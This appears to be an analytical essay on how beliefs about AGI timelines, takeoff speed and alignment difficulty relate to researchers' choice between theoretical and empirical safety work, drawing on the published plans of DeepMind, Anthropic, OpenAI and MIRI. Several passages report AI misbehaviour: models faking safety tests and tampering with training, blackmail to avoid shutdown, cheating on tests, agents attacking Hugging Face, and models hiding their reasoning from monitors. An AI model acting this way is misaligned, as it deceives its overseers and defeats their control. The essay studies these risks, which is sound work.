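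Cotra and Hubinger shared a broad method and expected rapid change, but they disagreed about whether empirical work has to meet a worst-case standard. Hubinger's main worry was deception. He said researchers can adjust how they train a model but currently have little idea whether a given adjustment makes a deceptive model more or less likely. He therefore thought only interpretability could rule deception out, and he found it hard to imagine success without it. Cotra was willing to settle for tests that supply most of what developers need.

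People with the same specialty also gave very different risk estimates. Nora Belrose and Neel Nanda both led interpretability teams when McLean spoke to them, yet Belrose's estimate for AI takeover was about a tenth of the minimum that Nanda later gave Palisade Research for extinction. The questions and dates differ, but such a large gap suggests that researchers' methods are not a reliable guide to their beliefs.

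Nine participants thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments for AI risk, especially those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Four extended the criticism to research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that purely theoretical projects had not worked well in the past and that current ones, including Wentworth's, would not work well either. This belief about whether a method works requires no view about when AGI will arrive.

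Nobody from MIRI took part, because the staff McLean approached were unavailable. He considered this a serious gap, since many participants criticized the organization. A reader objected more broadly that people at or close to AI companies and Open Philanthropy dominated the sample. The reader expected them to be more optimistic than people at MIRI or Conjecture, and more likely to prefer empirical work to conceptual work. If so, the interviews allow comparisons among prosaic researchers but not between them and theorists.

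Another reader noticed two sets of complaints about the field among the participants, which seemed to be aimed at each other. Some people wanted AI safety to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme. Others wanted it to be more independent of the leading AI companies and to pay more attention to policy. Researchers' views of the companies could therefore divide the field as much as the choice between theory and experiment does. McLean published no breakdown that would test this.

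### Gradual progress is a separate question from dates

In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated several people in written conversations that MIRI published. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, he and Richard Ngo disagreed about consequentialism, in the sense used in the DeepMind poll, and about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky thought both ideas described the real world well enough to reason from. Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. He and Yudkowsky also argued about how to reason about such questions.

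Yudkowsky's debate with Paul Christiano was about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, traces the subject back to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many inventors building on each other's work over decades or centuries.

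Christiano's version of gradual progress is much faster than Hanson's. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). At 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years. So even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be far outside anyone's experience and leave only a few years to learn from the AI systems that caused it.

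The words "slow" and "fast" also make it easy to confuse takeoff with timelines. Christiano has argued that a slower takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because it has large effects well before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky thought this was misleading, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from today. Both points can be true. Suppose one person expects AI to transform the economy in 2042 and become superintelligent in 2050, while another expects superintelligence to arrive in 2035 with little warning. The first person expects large effects to begin eight years before superintelligence, but seven years after the date when the second person expects superintelligence.

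In 2022, Christiano, who did the most to define prosaic alignment, put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25% and the chance of a hard takeoff at 30%. His median date for transformative AI was therefore later than 2040. These fairly long timelines conflict with the common explanation, which predicts that prosaic researchers have short ones.

His reply to Yudkowsky's list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), begins with where they agree. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that this was much more likely than people destroying themselves with other technology. He thought AI systems that could cause a catastrophe might plausibly exist soon, and that there would probably be no consensus about the danger until it was already serious. He also saw a good chance that the world would respond unproductively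 even if there were a consensus. These agreements cover much of what a survey of risk estimates would measure.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what people can learn before developers first operate a dangerously intelligent AI. Yudkowsky says that developers will reach this point and must get alignment right on that "first critical try". Christiano agrees, but says researchers can still learn from experiments and failures before then. Two of the DeepMind respondents cited Christiano's objection when they rated Yudkowsky's claim, which they mostly agreed with but considered misleading.

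Other DeepMind respondents took the same position on Yudkowsky's claim that some problems will first appear only in fully dangerous situations. The claim was among those with the most agreement, but one respondent called it "misleadingly true" because researchers can deliberately create similar problems in weaker systems. Another, discussing a related item, said researchers can study, for example, AIs that tamper with their own reward signal or AIs whose goals matched the builders' intentions in training but not in new situations.

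Three separate questions are therefore involved, and each affects the choice of method differently.

| Question | Why it matters for method |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | A theory may need more time than there is |
| Will capabilities rise gradually? | Researchers can study near-AGI systems only if those systems exist for a while before AGI |
| Will weaker systems fail in the same ways as AGI? | Experiments on weaker systems prepare people for AGI only if the failures are similar |

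Someone can answer yes to the second question and no to the third. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* explained how this could happen, by comparing the risk from AI to a function that stays flat and then rises:

risk = max(0, *x*)

Here *x* is the amount by which an AI's capability exceeds the level at which it becomes dangerous. Suppose *x* starts at −50 and rises by 1 each month. Capability grows steadily, but the risk is zero for fifty months and then starts to climb. During those fifty months, each new model passes its safety tests and the developers become more confident in them. Then a model only slightly more capable than the last learns to fake the tests, and tampers with later training runs once the company uses it internally.

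The formula shows that gradual progress alone does not guarantee useful warnings, so a researcher who wants to rely on experiments must also believe that failures appear early or that people can produce them deliberately. However, the formula is too simple to be conclusive, since real systems may show partial versions of a failure well before the threshold.

People can also prepare for a sudden jump in capabilities without predicting one. Another commenter on the same essay pointed to a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky was openly undecided about the speed of takeoff but stressed the need to cope with the fastest plausible case. This applies the worst-case standard to takeoff. If other theorists reason this way, asking them how quickly they expect capabilities to rise would not reveal why they chose their method.

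### Judging the debate in 2026

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reassessed Yudkowsky's list in April 2026. Its author, who is not an alignment researcher, still agreed with most of the items but thought four years of AI progress had favoured Christiano. In 2022 Christiano had expected AI systems to learn from many short tasks and to speed up research by working closely with people, which the essay considers a good description of how developers train and use AI in 2026. The essay also says the sudden gain in capability Yudkowsky warned about had not yet come, although developers were already using their models heavily in AI research.

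The essay's main argument is that developers only have to get from one model to the next and can improve their methods along the way, so the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. In his list, Yudkowsky warns of a great change between safe and dangerous conditions, but phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" don't specify how powerful AI would be when that change comes. That threshold determines how much useful alignment work people can get from AI before it becomes dangerous.

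Several commenters thought this relied too heavily on present models. One agreed that, for current models, developers only need to handle the step from each model to the next, but doubted that this would be enough once an AI could work against them. The commenter was not sure that developers were handling even the current steps, since some recent models had lied to users or flattered them. The commenter also argued that AI was not yet doing research in the sense that matters, because people still had to guide it closely, so the absence of a sudden jump proved little. The essay also mentions a reviewer who did not consider current models relevant to alignment because he expected a paradigm change before AGI. In his case, a belief about paradigm continuity does lead to rejecting the prosaic approach, as the common explanation predicts.

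Commenters also disagreed about whether developers can make AI good at alignment research before it becomes dangerous. One argued that training improves skills that are easy to score, such as programming, but that the conceptual work alignment needs is hard to score. Another replied that published results on automated safety research were already stronger than those on automated capabilities research, partly because safety experiments often need less computing power. The first commenter objected that those results were not the kind of work that aligning a superintelligence requires, so the two sides were again disagreeing about which research counts.

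Christiano's own views may have changed. One commenter, who had spoken to him a few days earlier, reported that he now gave a slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. This is second-hand, and a person can stop expecting the four-year doubling while still expecting AI to improve in small steps. Another commenter had always found that definition odd, and had considered it implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anyone had seen anything remotely comparable. People on the same side of the debate had therefore been rejecting different versions of fast takeoff.

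### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term prediction on which they disagreed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for secondary school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

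Christiano explained in advance how much credit each forecaster should get. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the true outcome twice the probability that Christiano did:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

This is one bit of evidence, since log₂ 2 = 1. If no AI won, Christiano would have been slightly closer to the truth:

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10, or about 0.13 bits

Someone who initially trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would give 67% to Yudkowsky after a gold medal, or 52% to Christiano without one. Christiano later said that even this was a bigger update than he would ask anyone to make, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

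In July 2025 both Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, its model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the result, which meant Yudkowsky had won.

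The IMO result is weaker evidence about AI's mathematical ability than it seems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes this to bad luck in the choice of problems. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* points out that Google's specialized system AlphaProof had solved four of six a year earlier. Going from four problems to five is little evidence of a sudden jump. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck in 2022, since some years' problems suit machines better than others and four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold.

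A gold medal is even weaker evidence about alignment. Christiano expected one to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, roughly doubling the odds in each case. Because he would have counted the medal as evidence about both timelines and gradual progress, it can't show which of the two he had misjudged. He also thought the contest was a weak test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. As far as he could tell, he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for it.

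The forecast did not clearly set Yudkowsky apart from other AI researchers. One commenter believed most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Christiano admitted this made him uneasy and said he would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky had the more unusual opinion. The two had looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved in time.

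Yudkowsky did name some events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. One was that the world economy would double within four years before the world ended. That would test their dispute over gradual progress much more directly than a mathematics contest would. Christiano was willing to bet on it, but the terms were awkward because, if Yudkowsky was right, the evidence would arrive only when the end looked close, and he would have little time to spend his winnings.

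## What AI developers say they assume

The people in these polls and debates mostly spoke for themselves. AI developers also publish what they expect and how they chose their research. These documents help test the common explanation because they often state a belief, a method and the reasoning that connects them.

A company can plan for something without expecting it, though. Suppose that preparing for early AGI would cost *C*, that being unprepared if it came would cost *L*, and that preparation would prevent this loss. A company that weighs only these costs should prepare if the probability *p* of early AGI is high enough:

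*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If being unprepared for early AGI would cause a loss 20 times the cost of preparing, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of early AGI is above 5%. A company that puts that chance at 10% and one that puts it at 70% should then both prepare, and they could publish identical plans. Companies also write for customers, regulators and job applicants, so they have reasons to publish some beliefs and withhold others.

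### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. The lead author, Rohin Shah, worked with Ben Cottier on the 2019 diagram of disputed hypotheses. The approach is meant for AI that performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it depends on five assumptions.

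| Assumption | Meaning | Research choice |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm continuity | Developers keep improving AI by scaling up computation and data for learning and search | Work on training and monitoring systems of this kind |
| No human ceiling | Capabilities keep rising beyond those of the best humans | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Uncertain timelines | Powerful AI might plausibly exist by 2030 | Prefer measures that developers can add to current systems quickly |
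| Possible acceleration | AI that does research might speed up AI research | Prepare to give AI more of the safety work |
| Gradual progress | General capabilities do not jump far without a large increase in computation, data or research effort | Test methods on each generation of AI, and leave the problems of much stronger AI for later |

The authors consider two ways paradigm continuity could fail. Current methods might stop producing more capable AI, or a different approach might replace them. They argue against a stall by citing estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. If both trends continued, effective computation would grow by a factor of 4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 11 each year. They also argue against a replacement, because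 money and expertise favour current methods and no alternative shows similar promise, though they admit that history contains many paradigm shifts.

A stall would make much of DeepMind's research less relevant, but also less necessary, because dangerous AI would be further away. A replacement paradigm would be worse, because many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and DeepMind would have to rethink its approach from the beginning. The common explanation, which links prosaic research to paradigm continuity, is correct in this case. However, Shah and colleagues also give a practical reason to focus on current methods: nobody can plan without some model of how people will build AI. That reason would still apply if they thought a paradigm shift was fairly likely, much as Christiano's 2016 argument depended on only a moderate chance of prosaic AGI.

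Their assumption about timelines leads them to exclude foundational research from their approach. They say that such research might eventually do more for safety than quicker methods, but that it could take many years, and a leading AI developer needs measures it could use at any time. This clearly supports the claim that timelines affect the choice of method.

DeepMind's reasoning is weaker support for the claim that prosaic researchers have early median timelines. It requires only a plausible chance of AGI by 2030, and many of the forecasts DeepMind cites are later. Ajeya Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2052 in a 2020 forecast and 2040 two years later. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and those surveyed in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047. Someone who believed any of these dates could still accept DeepMind's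 reasoning. The reasoning also depends on DeepMind being a company that might build AGI, since a university theorist with the same timeline has no product to make safe at short notice.

Some AI systems have already passed human level, which the paper cites as evidence that AI will not stop there. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, compared with 2882 for the strongest human player ever, so it should win about 98.8% of the points in a match between them. The paper also found no principled reason why progress would stop once AI equalled the most capable people. It concludes that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because people alone could not keep up.

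For possible acceleration, the authors use a model from growth economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the amount of research effort. The model gives the growth rate of *A* as

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *A*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*

where *β* measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *θ* is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, research effort is proportional to efficiency, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Growth then speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. If *λ* − *β* were 0.2, for example, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 15%.

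The best data come from computer chess, where one estimate of *λ*/*β* is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This suggests a slowdown, but the 95% interval extends from about 0.54 to 1.12, so it doesn't rule out acceleration. Median estimates for other kinds of software are above 1, but not statistically significantly. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes acceleration look more likely than it is. Shah and colleagues conclude only that acceleration is plausible enough to plan for.

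They assume that progress will be gradual, with no large jumps relative to the computation, data and research effort that developers put in, but they make no claim about how much can change in a month. If automated researchers multiplied that effort, capabilities could rise extremely quickly and the assumption would still hold. A person can therefore accept gradual progress in this sense and still expect what McLean's participants called a hard takeoff.

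The paper gives two main kinds of evidence. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve, and average scores across many AI tests have risen fairly predictably. Individual skills can appear more suddenly. The paper looks for tasks on which models went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in a single step, and finds only a few. In one, GPT-3 learned to solve a set of arithmetic word problems after a more than tenfold increase in training computation.

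The authors expect gradual progress, so they do not require their methods to work on arbitrarily capable AI. They accept that supervising an AI that uses concepts people can't easily understand raises serious theoretical problems in the worst case. But they think a human overseer with AI assistance has enough advantages to supervise a moderately more capable AI, even if the same methods would fail on superintelligence. They say that if progress were completely unpredictable, protecting against every possible increase in capability would take too many resources to be feasible.

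Leaving problems for later works only if researchers notice when they become urgent. DeepMind, for example, deferred work on "goal drift", in which an AI learns new concepts while it works and its goals change as a result. DeepMind thought this unlikely in the near future, partly because AI was much worse than people at learning new skills from a few examples, an ability it mentioned the ARC-AGI puzzles as testing. The ARC Prize Foundation has since verified a score of 97.5% on the first version of that test (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). This removes one of the reasons for waiting, though it doesn't show that any system's goals are drifting.

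None of the five assumptions is about how hard alignment is. DeepMind plans to train models to be aligned, and also to monitor them and restrict their access in case the training fails. People can support both measures while disagreeing about how likely the training is to fail, and the paper's contributors seem to disagree about that. The core contributors include Alex Turner, who told McLean that the usual takeover story was outdated; Neel Nanda, who later put the chance of extinction at 10% or more; and Victoria Krakovna, who ran the DeepMind team's 2022 poll.

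Difficulty still matters to the plan in the long run. Monitoring can stop a misaligned AI from causing a disaster, but it can't make that AI do its best at aligning the next one. Shah and colleagues point out that alignment research could safely be handed over only to an aligned AI. If training fails to produce one, DeepMind could avoid harm for a while but would lose the help with alignment research that it expects from AI.

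### Anthropic's three scenarios

Difficulty is central to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company thought making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it described three scenarios in that range.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques, such as human feedback, are largely sufficient | Help people benefit from AI sooner, and help policymakers deal with its effects on society |
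| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control an AI that is much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and warn the world, so that institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI |

Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each scenario was. It planned to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better tests of how safe an AI is, and it expected both to be useful in every scenario. The techniques would make AI safe if that is achievable, and the tests would confirm it. If safety is impossible, the techniques would fail, which would be a warning sign, and the tests would help convince other people of this. This portfolio approach, as Anthropic calls it, lets people who disagree about difficulty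 work on the same projects.

Anthropic still aimed its portfolio mainly at the intermediate scenarios, because it thought safety research would make the most difference there. At the easier end of that range, it hoped to make a lot of progress by refining techniques such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles and feedback from AI. At the harder end, its best hope was interpretability. This focus does not imply that the company considered an intermediate scenario the most likely. A researcher who gives the pessimistic scenario a 60% chance might choose the same focus if the only useful thing they could do in that scenario were to raise the alarm.

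It may be hard to tell which scenario is real, because an AI that is deceiving its testers could pass the same tests as a safe one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and that either kind has a 90% chance of passing. A model that passes is still only 50% likely to be safe. Now suppose that an interpretability tool detects signs of deception in 60% of deceptive models and, by mistake, in 5% of safe ones. If the tool detects nothing, the probability that the model is safe rises to about 70% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40)). Anthropic does not claim to have such a tool. It says that telling a very good situation from a very bad one seems nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

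Anthropic bases its preference for experiments on a view of how science works, which would apply even if timelines were long. It says that rapid progress is hard without close contact with the thing under study, and that people who rely on theory alone may concentrate on problems that never arise. It mentions that researchers long assumed, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks might get stuck during training at settings that no small change would improve, and that they failed to foresee that tiny changes to an input could fool a network. Anthropic accepts that theory has a place, but expects empirical research to be more useful.

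Anthropic and DeepMind also justified the same method with rather different beliefs about progress. In 2023, Anthropic said that large models differ from small ones in "sudden, unpredictable" ways, and gave this as a reason to study the largest models available. Shah and colleagues justified testing each generation of models by arguing that large jumps are rare. The two beliefs are partly compatible, since a particular skill can appear suddenly while general ability rises smoothly. But a survey asking researchers whether they expected sudden or gradual progress would not have shown which of them did experiments.

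People at Anthropic tended to think their picture of rapid AI progress was more likely right than wrong, but the company asked readers to accept only that it was too plausible to dismiss, because that was enough to justify preparing. In a footnote, Anthropic defended a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. Starting from the roughly 250-fold increase in computation between GPT-2 and GPT-3, it expected the computation for the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold over the next five years. Many of its staff felt that a jump of this size could produce human-level performance on most tasks.

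### Disagreement about difficulty within Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers have since published quite different views of how alignment is going. In 2022, Jan Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote about automating alignment research. He later moved to Anthropic, where he wrote *Alignment is not solved* after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. He said he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

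Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI tries to make the tested model misbehave, for example by confronting it with an imminent shutdown it can avoid only by harming people, and a separate AI judges what it does. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. Anthropic's models became much better aligned by this measure between May and November 2025. A modest amount of extra training data and some new training exercises also almost eliminated one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

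Earlier in 2025, he had been worried because developers were using much more reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models lied, cheated on programming tests or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says did not age well. His expectations about this part of alignment changed a lot within a year, but he kept studying current models through experiments.

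Leike still thinks nobody has solved the hard part of the problem, supervising AI whose actions people no longer understand. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Leike is optimistic because he thinks people don't have to align superintelligence themselves, but only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He argues that this AI could work out how to align superintelligence if people could eventually have done so themselves.

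One commenter thought this overlooked the risk of replacing many human scientists with copies of a few models, since closely related models may all make the same subtle mistake. Human scientists work independently and make different mistakes, so they can correct one another. Research also involves many small judgements, such as what to plot or which result looks interesting, and people could not check them all.

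Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is less optimistic than Leike, but he likes current models. He says it would be a close call whether to trust the idealized wishes of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, or those of a typical person. He expects developers to succeed at removing misbehaviour that is easy to detect, but he thinks they will need to do more than that.

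Leike and Hubinger mostly agree about the models that people can test today, and they agree that the hardest problems are unsolved. They disagree mainly about whether the field is on course to solve those problems. Their methods do not reflect this disagreement. Hubinger favours "model organisms", AI models in which researchers deliberately produce a form of misalignment to study it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he values them as "a testing ground for iteration". Leike's team also iterates, improving its models by measuring a problem, trying a remedy and measuring again.

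### OpenAI's goals and its view of progress

In 2023, OpenAI announced a programme called Superalignment, with the goal of solving the technical problem of aligning superintelligence within four years, according to the blog Inkeybit. The deadline is weak evidence of how difficult OpenAI's researchers expected the problem to be, because a company might set the same deadline if it thought superintelligence could arrive soon afterwards, however hard alignment is.

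OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes a change in the company's beliefs about AI progress. OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It thought the only way to practise for that moment was to treat much weaker systems with exaggerated caution, so it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now considers the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from how people use it.

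OpenAI's belief in gradual progress clearly affected its decisions about releasing models, but the company does not say that it took up or gave up any kind of alignment research as a result. It says it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". It also warns against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned AI by default, because lessons from earlier models may not apply to later ones. It expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years.

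The new view is convenient for a company that sells access to its models, since it implies that selling access makes AI safer. It could still be correct, and DeepMind's paper gives a lot of evidence for a similar view. OpenAI's page gives much less, so readers can't easily tell whether the company adopted its release policy because of the belief or began emphasizing the belief because it fit the policy.

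Critics had similar trouble separating what OpenAI believes from how it presents itself. In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an author writing in a personal capacity objected both to OpenAI's strategy and to how OpenAI communicated it, and found the two objections hard to disentangle. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* treats OpenAI's page as a sincere argument. He considered it a strong document given its assumptions, and mainly disputed the assumptions themselves, several of which he strongly disagreed with.

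In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set another goal, to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has met this goal by its own measurements and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened at least once in more than half of its successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

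The date for the automated researcher is later than the 2027 deadline for Superalignment. In September 2026, with about a year of the original four left, OpenAI said it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI that can fully take over its own improvement, and could not assume that alignment would keep pace with capabilities. It still hoped that an automated researcher could work on alignment, the method Leike and his colleagues described in 2022. Shah and colleagues also support automation, but as a way to speed up alignment research rather than as the main aim.

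### Calls for more time

By September 2026, some leaders of AI companies thought that AI was close to improving itself and that alignment was not ready. The common explanation does not clearly predict what such people will do, just as it does not for Conjecture's staff.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave his own view in *An Alien Mind* (2026), published the same day as the company's progress report. He strongly expects that AI could keep improving at its recent speed until it drives its own development. He thinks the central problem of alignment is generalization, meaning whether an AI will still act on the values it learned in training in new situations. He says rewarding aligned behaviour can be very effective "in the average case" but can fail in situations that training did not cover.

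He gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to one limit, not trying to manipulate people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

Pachocki also says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization. He thinks one is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI, so he concludes that testing alignment methods is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. A foundational researcher might agree that there is no satisfactory theory but conclude that people urgently need one. The two could therefore agree about both timelines and difficulty but choose different methods because they disagree about whether people can develop a theory in time.

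OpenAI has tested alignment mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this method. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

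He responds by looking for better ways to monitor AI, including monitors that can examine the network's internal activity, which is still prosaic research. He also thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he also called for mandatory safety rules.

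Competition is another reason for OpenAI's choice of research. Pachocki says the company focuses on AI that can improve itself because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this does not mean the research community as a whole should speed up. A company may therefore do work that it would prefer everyone to do more slowly, so its beliefs about alignment can't fully explain its research.

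OpenAI's recent pauses show why slowing down can be difficult even within one company. In August, it restricted work on its new model, Astra, to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days after Pachocki's essay. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. All three steps are about supervising AI companies or giving people more time,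 and none requires Anthropic to change how it does alignment research.

Shorter timelines may not be the reason for Amodei's proposal, either. Earlier in 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted the specific direction of progress in programming. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* adds that Amodei's basic model of how AI improves with scale had not changed since 2017, and that the interview contained essentially no discussion of alignment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was more concerned that political institutions move too slowly. He pointed out that in only four years, AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

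People can also run short of time without changing their forecasts. Someone whose median year for AGI has always been 2030 had seven years left in 2023 and has four in 2026. If alignment research has progressed more slowly than they hoped, they have a good reason to ask for a slowdown now, even though a survey would record the same timeline in both years.

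## What theory-focused and worst-case groups say they assume

MIRI has changed its main research focus several times, and in its strategy updates it usually explains what its staff believed and why they were changing course. These updates are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the common explanation that beliefs about AGI determine a group's methods. If that explanation is right, each change of work should follow a change of belief and suit the new belief.

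MIRI's first change of direction fits this pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to a strategy update by MIRI (2024). They assumed that an AI more intelligent than people would also be more moral, in which case nobody would need to align it. Yudkowsky then looked into the problem and decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

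### Theory for any timeline

MIRI made foundational research its focus in 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the problems it chose. One is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not had time to prove. Another is how an AI could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The AI can't predict everything the successor would do, because then the successor would not be more intelligent. It also can't prove that the successor's logic is sound if both use the same logic, because it would in effect be proving its own logic consistent. Gödel showed that no sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can do that.

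Soares and Fallenstein expected that solutions would help whether smarter-than-human AI came in "ten years or in one hundred years". They asked why anyone should start now if such AI was likely to be decades away, but they treated this as an objection to answer and did not offer a long timeline as a reason to choose theory.

They also wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment rather than with making AI more capable, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. Time matters a little to whether people can make progress immediately, because most of the work of aligning a real system can't begin until someone has a working design for it. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early research to McLean on similar grounds.

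The criterion about leaving problems to AI conflicts with Vladimir Nesov's more recent defence of theory, which relies on AI systems to complete the research. Soares and Fallenstein were willing to leave some of the work to early AI systems if people could trust the results. But they did not think it was safe to have an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers work out how to build AIs that tolerate programmers' mistakes. Nesov and MIRI both defended theory without relying on long timelines, but they had different expectations about who would finish it.

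### The machine learning agenda of 2016

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would spend most of its time on a second agenda. MIRI described its research overall as "agnostic" about when AI would match human general reasoning and whether that AI would resemble the machine learning of the time. But recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods could be very powerful, so MIRI wanted to study what would happen if such methods produced AGI.

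In this case, a belief about paradigm continuity became more plausible and MIRI then began work that suited it, as the common explanation predicts. The belief did not have to be strong, since MIRI was only exploring one possibility. In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) also gave a practical reason for the new agenda, saying it might encourage more machine learning researchers to work on alignment.

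*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight problems. The first is to make a system notice when its training data leave a question open. The paper illustrates this with an old parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks were all photographed on a sunny day and the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned only to recognize brightness. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds and ask for help. Another problem, "mild optimization", is to design a system that stops once it has achieved its goal well enough, instead of using ever more resources to do slightly better.

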